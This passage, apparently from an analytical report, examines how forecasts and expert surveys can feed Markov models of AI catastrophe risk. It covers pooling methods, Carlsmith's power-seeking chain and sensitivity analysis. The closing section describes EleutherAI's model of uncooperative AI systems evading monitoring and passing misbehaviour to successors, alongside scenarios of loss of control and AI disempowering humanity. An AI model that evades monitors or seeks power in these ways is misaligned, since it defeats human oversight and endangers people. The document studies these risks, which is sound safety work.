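Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four questions were independent, someone who had trusted the groups equally beforehand should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four depend on the speed of AI progress. If together they provide only as much evidence as one question, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

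Across all subjects, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Experts on climate technology were too optimistic. Their median forecast for the cost of clean hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they work on, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, the AI experts' better results are weaker evidence of skill than they seem.

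Individual participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, but failed to beat the very simple methods of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### AI-enabled epidemics

A later study by the institute asked questions much more like those an MDP needs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how it would change with certain AI capabilities and precautions, which correspond to the states and actions of an MDP. The median expert's answers included:

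| Condition | Risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

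The experts were therefore badly wrong about when the world would enter the new state. Their estimate of the risk in that state, 1.5%, may not apply now, because they may have thought of the virology test as a sign of much broader abilities that would arrive along with it in the 2030s. An AI system that passes the test years early may be less dangerous than the one they imagined. The experts also gave a lower figure for an AI that really enabled half of non-experts to make a virus than for one that does well on a test, although the first sounds more dangerous. The two medians are close enough that this could be noise.

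The timing forecast proved wrong within months, but the risk estimate could take centuries to check. By the formula above, it would take about 260 years of observing the whole world to tell an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and strong forecasters, called LEAP. Its 2026 results suggest that the old problem persists. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were low, and the institute thinks recent results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panel disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2030.

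The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panellists surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months before. A single upward revision may be a sensible response to news. But if the panel revised upward every time, its earlier forecasts would have been too low on average, because calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds.

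Not everyone errs in that direction. A writer at Planned Obsolescence who registered forecasts for 2025 in December 2024 slightly overestimated AI's benchmark performance and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenues. Raising every expert forecast would have made that writer's benchmark forecasts worse.

In an MDP with separate states for different levels of capability, this record is evidence about how fast the process moves from one level to the next. It gives an analyst grounds to raise the probabilities of those transitions, or at least to widen their ranges. It provides little evidence about the chance of theft or loss of control once a level is reached.

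### Does short-term accuracy say anything about long-run risk?

The most accurate forecasters in the tournament disagreed about the risk of extinction, so they offer no shared view that deserves extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, and none was statistically significant.

One explanation is that forecasting skill doesn't extend to events eighty years away. The test was also weak. It had only 38 questions, and the participants were all experts or proven forecasters, so the differences between them were small. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why assuming no change did so well. People who expect AI to cause an extreme break with the past could easily lose points on such questions and still be right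 about AI.

An MDP avoids some of this difficulty because it needs probabilities for the next quarter, not for 2100. Short-term accuracy is directly relevant to the move from Normal to Weights stolen, but much less relevant to what happens after a loss of control. That also takes place within a quarter, but the situation would be unfamiliar.

Karger and colleagues suggest choosing short-term questions that are linked to the long-run risk. Good early warning signs should correlate strongly with the eventual outcome and weakly with each other, so that each adds information. The AI Digest's survey of yearly AI forecasts serves a similar purpose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the survey helps track how closely events resemble the *AI 2027* scenario, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. The weakness of this approach is that somebody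 has to judge which signs correlate with a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues also propose *reciprocal scoring*, in which skilled forecasters are randomly divided into separate teams and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100 or a state the world never enters. If the teams cannot collude and everyone expects the others to think hard, a forecaster's best strategy should be to work out the most reasonable answer, because thoughtful people on the other team will probably arrive at it too.

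The tournament used a version of this for questions about years after 2030, with participants predicting the answers of both experts and superforecasters. Those who did best gave much lower probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

| | Everyone in the group | Best fifth at reciprocal scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

These lower figures deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. Karger and colleagues report that the two skills are highly correlated for short-term questions. But the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they did no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community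 whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so they may have known how the others would answer.

A prediction of other people's opinions is also easy to mistake for an opinion about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error involving a survey question framed in this way.

Reciprocal scoring can make people take an unanswerable question seriously and give them quick feedback. It could also reveal that two groups don't understand each other's reasons. In the malware pilot by Murray and colleagues, one group answered 72% for the hardest exercise and the other answered 38%. Probably neither group would have predicted the other's answer.

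Reciprocal scoring cannot correct an error that everyone shares. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics by July 2025 at 2.3%, so a forecaster who predicted that figure would have had a perfect reciprocal score for three years. Karger and colleagues accept that the method is only a proxy and want researchers to keep checking it against real outcomes.

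The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%. On the logarithmic score, the experts would gain 2.2 points on the superforecasters if he does, and lose less than 0.1 if he doesn't.

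## Combining experts who disagree

Two experts with equally good records can give very different answers, but each cell of a transition table needs a single number. Cooke's seed questions may show how much weight to give each expert, but the analyst still has to choose how to average their answers. For rare events, different ways of averaging the same answers can give results that differ by a factor of five or more.

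### Three surveys from 2026

Before averaging experts' estimates, an analyst should check that the experts were answering the same question. Three large surveys on AI risk from 2026 appear to disagree enormously, but much of the gap comes from differences in their questions.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

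The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed it, and 87% of those who did work or have worked for the US government.

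| Survey | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities | Five years to September 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | Median expert 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | By 2050 | Median expert 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
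| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Human extinction caused by AI | 50 years | A majority said under 1% |

The Delphi experts' 21.5% and the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for 2030, which was 1% even with rapid progress, use different definitions of catastrophe. The institute's requires some 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's requires a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The institute notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would pass the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold, if losses are added up over the period and all of them are attributed to AI.

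The institute's smaller event is a fairer comparison because it also has a $100 billion threshold. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 15%, which is close to 21.5%. Some disagreement remains, because the institute's event requires only 50 deaths and can involve any kind of AI risk, so it should be more likely than a catastrophe from one category out of 24, yet its estimate is lower. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

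The national security survey shows how much estimates depend on the event being asked about, even when the same people answer. Someone who gives a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control and a 3% chance of a catastrophe with ten million deaths can consistently give the first at most a 9% chance (3/33) of leading to the second before 2050. In the five-state example, the chance of catastrophe from Loss of control is 40.4%. The respondents must have had something much milder than that state in mind, and an analyst who entered their 33% as the chance of reaching it would greatly overstate the risk.

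Differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement. Even on a single question about loss of control, with one time limit, the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The answers clustered at both ends, so relatively few were near the median of 33%. The survey closed before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, and the answers might look different now.

The respondents also disagreed about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. About a third said less than 1%, 12% said 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues highlight that 61% of the 56 people who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own limit. That 61% includes the 16% whose two answers fell in the same range, some of whom may put the risk below their limit. In an MDP, such limits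 belong in the rewards rather than the transition probabilities.

### Three ways to average

Suppose that three experts have understood a question in the same way and still answer 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The *arithmetic mean* is their sum divided by three, or 7.0%. The *median* is the middle answer, 1%. For the *geometric mean of odds*, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts back:

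(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.0136, or about 1.3%

The rules react very differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 60% | 20.4% | 1% | 2.4% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. A simulation that picks an expert at random for each run, like the ransomware study's, produces the same figure. Averaging also keeps the transition table valid, because if each expert's row adds up to 100%, so does the average row. Its main weakness is that the highest answer almost determines the result. One alarmist can raise the mean a great deal, but it hardly moves when the most optimistic expert lowers their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million.

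The median is useful for summarising large surveys because it limits the effect of alarmists, typing errors and people who misread the question. But it ignores how far apart the answers are, so 0.9%, 1% and 1.1% give the same result as 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Taking the median for each transition separately can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts estimate the chances of staying in Loss of control, recovering, and moving to Catastrophe. The first answers 80%, 15% and 5%, the second 50%, 10% and 40%, and the third 20%, 70% and 10%. The medians are 50%, 15% and 10%, which add up to 75%.

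The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, which is how many people think about rare events. If a discovery multiplies every expert's odds by five, it also multiplies the pooled odds by five. With the arithmetic mean, averaging the three updated answers gives 20%, but updating the average gives 27%. The two agree if the analyst also shifts weight towards the experts who had thought the discovery more likely. The weakness of the geometric mean is that a single answer of zero makes the pooled result zero, whatever the other experts say.

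For choosing precautions, the arithmetic mean seems the best default, because expected harm is proportional to probability. If each of the three experts has an equal chance of being right, a precaution that prevents the catastrophe and costs 3% as much as the harm is worth taking at the mean of 7.0%, though it would look like a waste at 1.3%. Before using the mean, someone should check that the expert who said 20% didn't misread the question.

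### Averaging before or after running the model

The analyst can average the experts' probabilities and run the model once, or run the model for each expert and average the results. The two methods can give different answers because the model multiplies probabilities as well as adding them.

Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance of theft and a 20% chance of catastrophe after a theft, while another gives 2% for both. The first expert's risk is 4% and the second's is 0.04%, which average 2.0%. Averaging the inputs first gives 11% × 11%, or 1.2%. The gap is the covariance of the two inputs, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

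mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

Here the covariance is 0.8 percentage points, because the expert who worries about theft also worries about what follows. If one expert had said 20% and 2%, and the other 2% and 20%, each would have put the overall risk at 0.4%. Multiplying their average inputs would still give 1.2%, three times either expert's estimate. Both panels have the same averages, so an analyst who keeps only those can't tell the panels apart.

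In the five-state example, the effect is larger. Here are two invented experts and the averages of their answers, all under the same policy:

| Chance per quarter | Worried expert | Relaxed expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to Weights stolen | 6% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Normal to Loss of control | 2% | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Normal to Safe | 1% | 3.5% | 2.25% |
| Weights stolen to Loss of control | 6% | 1% | 3.5% |
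| Weights stolen to Safe | 2% | 6.5% | 4.25% |
| Weights stolen to Catastrophe | 2% | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Loss of control to Normal | 20% | 38% | 29% |
| Loss of control to Catastrophe | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| **Eventual risk from Normal** | **64.5%** | **2.1%** | **23.6%** |

The average of 64.5% and 2.1% is 33.3%, almost ten points above the result from the average table. The average table treats both theft and recovery as fairly likely, a combination neither expert believes in.

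The analyst should therefore run the model once per expert, using only that expert's answers, and average the results only at the end. Showing the separate results also lets the reader see that 33% is the midpoint between near safety and probable disaster.

This requires experts who can answer every question. A security specialist may estimate only theft while somebody else estimates loss of control, much as Saeri and colleagues let their experts skip unfamiliar risks. The analyst then has to decide how to pair the answers. If the two estimates of theft are 20% and 2%, and the two estimates of what follows are also 20% and 2%, the average risk is 2.0% when the high estimates are paired with each other, 0.4% when each high estimate is paired with a low one, and 1.2% when the pairing is random. Random pairing assumes that the answers are unrelated. One remedy is to ask a few generalists to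 fill in the whole table and use their answers to judge how strongly pessimism about one step goes with pessimism about the next.

### Carlsmith's chain and a headline of 1.6%

The best-known attempt to multiply experts' probabilities for AI catastrophe starts from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He asked how likely it is that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divided the question into six steps:

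- it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic situation
- people have strong incentives to build and use them
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy
- some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways
- this grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe

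Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, although he later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, adapts the chain and argues that most people overestimate the danger. It drops the first step by assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets built, and adds one to leave out disasters that somebody orders an AI to cause. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert:

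| Step, given the ones before it | Average, everyone | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
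| **Product of the averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct answer to the whole question** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The author then ran 5,000 simulations. Each run drew one survey answer at random for each step, independently of the other steps, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the runs was 1.6%, which is the essay's headline figure.

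The results are low because one small draw sharply reduces the product, and no later draw can raise it. For example, four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and even a later draw of 100% would leave it unchanged. The essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

A small example shows how much of this comes from the choice of mean and how much from the independent draws. Suppose only two people had answered, one giving 80% for each of six steps and the other 20%. Their own products are 26% and 0.006%. Compare keeping each person's answers together with shuffling them as the essay does:

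| | Answers kept together | Answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the products | 13.1% | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean of the products | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of products below 3% | 50% | 89% |

Shuffling cuts the arithmetic mean to an eighth and makes low-risk worlds look far more common. It leaves the geometric mean unchanged, because the same answers are multiplied together either way. So the essay's 1.6% comes almost entirely from using a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of its runs should be close to 18.7%, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means. The essay's own estimate is perhaps 15%. The claim that most worlds are low-risk, however, depends on independence, and the author warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

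Whether to use the geometric mean depends on the question. The author took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The question there is how likely it is that none exist, and an average can't answer that. If a coin toss had decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but the chance of none would be 50%. For a catastrophe, we do want the average. If a coin toss had decided whether our risk is 20% or 0.2%, the chance of catastrophe would be 10.1%. The geometric mean is 2%, about a fifth of the actual risk.

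The essay still has a point about planning. If the risk is either very high or very low, a policy designed for a 10% risk may suit neither case, and finding out which is true could be very valuable. In the essay's analysis, the most useful thing to learn would be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

### The MTAIR model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the researchers who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. They can also include broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, and choose how much weight to give them.

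The model represents *second-order uncertainty* by replacing each probability with a distribution. It converts the reviewers' answers for a step to log-odds, fits a normal distribution to them, and converts the result back to probabilities. It then draws a probability for each of the six steps independently and multiplies them. In one run, half of the results were below 1% and a tenth were above 15%.

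Yet the median reviewer's own answers multiply to 9.15%. The comparison is rough, because users can change which reviewers the model includes, but a median below 1% poorly describes what these people believe. Some reviewers have no such product because they didn't accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question. Pooling the answers step by step leaves them out, so an analyst should also ask for an overall estimate that doesn't depend on the model's structure.

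The project's researchers also tested wider distributions. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, the median result fell to about 0.75%, as though greater uncertainty reduced the risk. The mean fell only slightly, and it fell at all only because they had held each step's median fixed instead of its mean.

The effect reverses when the chain lists steps to safety instead of steps to disaster. Suppose humanity survives only if six things go right, each with a 50% chance. The risk is then 98.4%. If each chance is instead equally likely to be 20% or 80%, the median risk rises to 99.6%, while the mean stays at 98.4%. The same uncertainty can therefore raise or lower the median depending on which kind of steps someone lists, so the median is a bad guide to how dangerous the world is.

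### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

A different objection applies to Carlsmith's chain even when each step has a single probability and no simulation is run. Critics say that dividing an event into many steps makes almost anything look unlikely, a mistake sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

Part of the complaint is psychological. People hesitate to answer 98% even for steps that are nearly certain. When asked about a loss of control, for example, they may also answer for today's world instead of the more dangerous one in which the earlier steps have happened. An expert who underestimates every step in these ways will get a product that is far too small.

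The other part is about structure. A chain follows one route, and each added step is another chance to leave out a way around it. In the five-state example, the single route in which a theft leads straight to catastrophe has a probability of 6.3%, less than a third of the eventual 20.6%. The rest comes from losses of control, with or without a theft, and from histories in which people recover once but fail to recover later. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges a similar gap in Carlsmith's chain, which treats AGI as if people only ever had to contain one. If each new system carried an independent 5% risk, the combined risk from ten would be 40%.

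Defenders of the chain can reply that the multiplication is correct by the rules of probability, as long as people give conditional answers. The essay's survey also suggests that the bias is modest. The product of the average answers was 18.7%, about a fifth lower than the direct answer of 23.2%. For the experts, the product was 29.6%, about a quarter lower than the direct answer of 39.1%. Even this difference may not be bias, since a product of averages leaves out any tendency of the same people to be pessimistic at every step. On the other hand, the respondents may have adjusted their direct answer to fit the six they had just given, which would make the bias look smaller than it is.

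The essay also includes a test with four steps instead of six, in which the geometric mean hardly changed. This provides little evidence about the objection, because the author made the shorter chain by multiplying answers people had already given, so it contains whatever bias the longer one had. The critics claim that people would answer differently if asked about fewer steps, and only a new survey could test that.

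A chain of conditions can also make disaster look too likely. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, lists things that must all go right if humanity is to survive. If there were ten such conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of disaster would be 89%. But such a list leaves out ways people might survive without meeting every condition, and whoever sets the probabilities can underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once they see it coming. Soares would answer that AI is a special case, because many groups are building it and any one of them could cause the catastrophe.

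An MDP avoids part of the problem because it can include several routes, repeated attempts and recoveries. But it can't account for routes left out of the model, and the experts still have to imagine that earlier events have happened. An analyst could measure the bias by randomly dividing the experts into two groups, asking one about steps to catastrophe and the other about steps to safety, and comparing the risks their answers imply. An easier check is to ask every expert for the ten-year risk before showing them the model, and then run it with their own transition probabilities. An expert who first said 20% but whose transition probabilities imply 2% should see both figures and decide which to change.

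## How much the risk estimate moves with its inputs

If an expert estimates a 20% risk but their inputs imply 2%, they need to know which inputs affect the result most. The simplest way to find out is to change one input at a time. The table below shows the eventual risk of catastrophe from Normal when each of the eight probabilities in the five-state example is doubled or halved, with the chance of staying in the same state adjusted so that the row still adds up to 100%. The baseline risk is 20.6%.

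| Transition | Chance per quarter | Risk if doubled | Risk if halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to Weights stolen | 3% | 23.8% | 17.4% |
| Normal to Loss of control | 1% | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| Normal to Safe | 2% | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Weights stolen to Loss of control | 3% | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| Weights stolen to Safe | 4% | 14.7% | 27.3% |
| Weights stolen to Catastrophe | 1% | 25.9% | 17.2% |
| Loss of control to Normal | 30% | 16.2% | 25.9% |
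| Loss of control to Catastrophe | 10% | 25.9% | 16.2% |

The risk estimate changes most with the probabilities of reaching safety. Doubling the chance of moving from Normal to Safe lowers the risk by 6.4 percentage points, while doubling the chance of any one dangerous transition raises it by at most 5.4. This is a problem because incident reports and security ratings provide some evidence about theft and loss of control, but nothing comparable exists for how soon the danger might end permanently.

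A ten-year limit changes how the inputs rank by their effect on the risk. The baseline risk is then 13.7%. Doubling the chance of moving from Normal to Safe lowers it to 11.0%, while instead doubling the chance of moving from Loss of control to Catastrophe raises it to 18.3%. The change to Safe has less effect under this limit because many of the catastrophes it prevents would have happened after year ten.

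The theft probability has little influence on the risk estimate. Setting it to zero gives a risk of 11.1%, and raising it to 97% per quarter, the most the row allows, gives 29.8%. Even near-certain theft doesn't make catastrophe likely, because most thefts in this example still end in Safe.

### Why speeding everything up changes only the timing

Halving the chance of recovery from Loss of control has the same effect on the long-run risk as doubling the chance of catastrophe there, because the risk depends only on the share of exits that are recoveries. That share is three in four in the original table, and either change lowers it to three in five.

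The same is true of every state. If the chances of leaving Normal for Weights stolen, Loss of control and Safe are a, b and c, the equation for Normal is

(a + b + c) · N = a · W + b · L

Multiplying a, b and c by the same factor doesn't change the eventual risk, because the factor cancels. Doubling all three leaves it at 20.6%, but halves the average time in Normal from 22.7 quarters to 11.3 and raises the ten-year risk from 13.7% to 16.9%.

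A general acceleration of AI would leave the long-run risk unchanged if it sped up theft, loss of control and the end of the danger equally. A pause that slowed all three equally would delay any catastrophe without making it less likely in the long run. The benefit of early pauses in Gan's hazard models comes mostly from assuming that safety research continues while capability does not advance.

### The fundamental matrix

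Recalculating the whole model for every change works with five states but becomes tedious with fifty. A general method starts by splitting the transition table into two parts. Q holds the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states, and R holds those of moving from them into absorbing states. The *fundamental matrix* is

F = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

where I is again the table in which nothing moves. (Textbooks usually call it N, which here already stands for the risk from Normal.) Each power of Q gives the chances of being in each state after that many steps, so their sum gives the expected number of steps spent in each state. For the example, in quarters:

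| Starting from | In Normal | In Weights stolen | In Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.7 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Weights stolen | 6.4 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Loss of control | 17.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

The chances of ending in each absorbing state are then the product F · R.

The same matrix gives the effect of a small change. Suppose the chance of moving from state i to state j rises by ε and the chance of staying in i falls by ε. With h for the risk from each state, as before,

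change in the risk from Normal ≈ ε · F(Normal, i) · [h(j) − h(i)]

The process spends an average of F(Normal, i) quarters in state i, and in each of them it has an extra chance ε of making a move that changes the risk from h(i) to h(j). For theft, the effect per unit of ε is 22.7 × (27.7% − 20.6%), so each percentage point added to the quarterly transition probability raises the risk by about 1.6 percentage points.

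For larger changes, dividing by 1 + ε · [F(i, i) − F(j, i)] makes the result exact, where F(j, i) is zero if j is absorbing. Doubling the chance of theft adds three percentage points to it, which gives a 4.8-point increase in risk before the correction. Dividing by 1.49 gives the 3.2 points in the first table. Each additional point of theft probability raises the risk by less because the process spends less time in Normal.

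Raising the probability of moving from Weights stolen to Catastrophe by one percentage point adds 6.2 points of risk, but the same increase for the move from Loss of control back to Normal removes only 0.24. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014) reports that many chains of practical interest are likewise extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and insensitive to others. That result concerns the long-run share of time a process spends in each state, not its chance of absorption.

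The ranking also depends on what counts as an equal change. The transition from loss of control to Catastrophe looks unimportant per percentage point, at 0.7, but it ties for the largest increase when doubled, because doubling it adds ten points. An analyst should vary each probability over the range that experts consider plausible. Raising theft from 1% to 10%, the expert's range in the earlier theft question, raises the risk from 15.8% to 25.8%. If the chance of catastrophe during a loss of control could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, the risk ranges from 11.2% to 31.2%.

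### When several inputs are wrong together

Changing any one input by a factor of two keeps the risk between 14.1% and 27.3%. But the risk is 66.7% if all eight inputs are wrong by a factor of two in the dangerous direction, and 2.5% if they are all wrong by that much in the other direction. The first table alone therefore makes the estimate look far more reliable than it is.

Testing one input at a time also misses interactions between inputs. Doubling the chance of theft adds 3.2 points to the risk estimate, and doubling the chance of catastrophe after a theft adds 5.4. Doubling both adds 10.3, more than the sum of 8.6, because the additional thefts are also more likely to lead to catastrophe.

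Monte Carlo simulation covers such combinations because it varies all the inputs at once. It shows how widely the results spread, but not which inputs are responsible. *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the results. The first-order index of an input X, for a result Y, is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance in the risk estimate that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value. The *total* index also includes every interaction that involves that input.

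Suppose that only two inputs are uncertain, each is equally likely to be low or high, and the two are independent. The eventual risks are:

| | Catastrophe after theft: 0.1% a quarter | Catastrophe after theft: 10% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Theft: 1% a quarter | 12.6% | 28.3% |
| Theft: 10% a quarter | 15.9% | 60.2% |

The average risk is 29.3%. Learning the theft probability would remove 22% of the variance, and learning the danger after a theft would remove 64%. The remaining 14% comes from the interaction between the two, which counts toward both total indices. Research into what thieves could do with the weights would therefore narrow this estimate more than research into how often they succeed.

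If the two inputs are correlated, with a 90% chance that both are low or both are high, the average risk rises to 35.0%. Learning only about theft would now remove 81% of the variance, and learning only about the danger after theft would remove 91%. These add up to 172% because learning one input also gives a lot of information about the other, so the indices no longer split the variance into separate shares.

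*Shapley values* solve this with a method the economist Lloyd Shapley developed for sharing the gains from cooperation. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another, credits each with the variance it removes, and averages over every possible order. Learning about theft removes 81% of the variance if it comes first and 9% if it comes second, so theft is credited with the average, 45%. The danger after a theft is credited with the other 55%.

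The drawback of Shapley values is that an input can receive credit just because it is correlated with another input. If experts who worry about theft also expect AI revenues to be high, revenue would get a positive Shapley value even though it isn't in the transition table.

A computer can run all of these analyses on a five-state model in seconds. Choosing the ranges and correlations is harder, because an input given too narrow a range will look unimportant under every method. An input that strongly affects the risk estimate may still have no effect on which action is best, and checking this takes a separate calculation.

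### EleutherAI's model of who builds the next AI

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model of whether people can keep control as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Its results depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs. It is a dynamical model, meaning a set of equations for quantities that change smoothly over time. It is not an MDP and has no actions, transition probabilities or catastrophe state.

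The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI systems into two pools. Labour is uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag the behaviour, and if that behaviour also tends to pass itself on to successor systems. The uncooperative pool starts at 5%, and three processes determine what happens to it:

- *Leakage*: 6.2% of the effort that cooperative labour puts into building more AI accidentally produces uncooperative labour.
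- *Self-propagation*: uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour does, apart from leakage and correction.
- *Monitoring and evasion*: people and cooperative AI systems get better at finding and fixing misbehaviour, while uncooperative systems get better at hiding it. Greater complexity also makes all AI systems harder to monitor.

At the start, monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour, and developers have fixed a little over half of that, or 28% of the total. The equations measure time by the growth of AI labour, so a faster takeoff leads to the same outcome sooner, much as speeding up all exits does in the five-state example.

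With EleutherAI's central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. By then, the fixed share of misbehaviour has fallen from 28% to about 19%, so 81% of newly produced uncooperative labour gets through. If a quarter of the labour is already uncooperative, the next share is

0.81 × (0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25) / 0.96 = 0.25

and the share stops changing. The division by 0.96 accounts for work that is lost when developers block misbehaviour.

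The 25% is a share of AI labour and shouldn't be read as a 25% chance of catastrophe. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, and says that this line is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes brings the share below it:

| Input | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | Below 3%, about half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative AI | At least 30% less effective than cooperative AI |
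| Monitoring relative to evasion | About three times better |
| Rate of fixing known misbehaviour | About six times faster |

Better monitoring has the same effect whether it comes from luck or investment. Faster fixing has sharply diminishing returns and can't push the uncooperative share much below 8%, because developers can only fix what they have found. Changing the initial uncooperative share or the leakage from human labour affects the path but not the long-run outcome.

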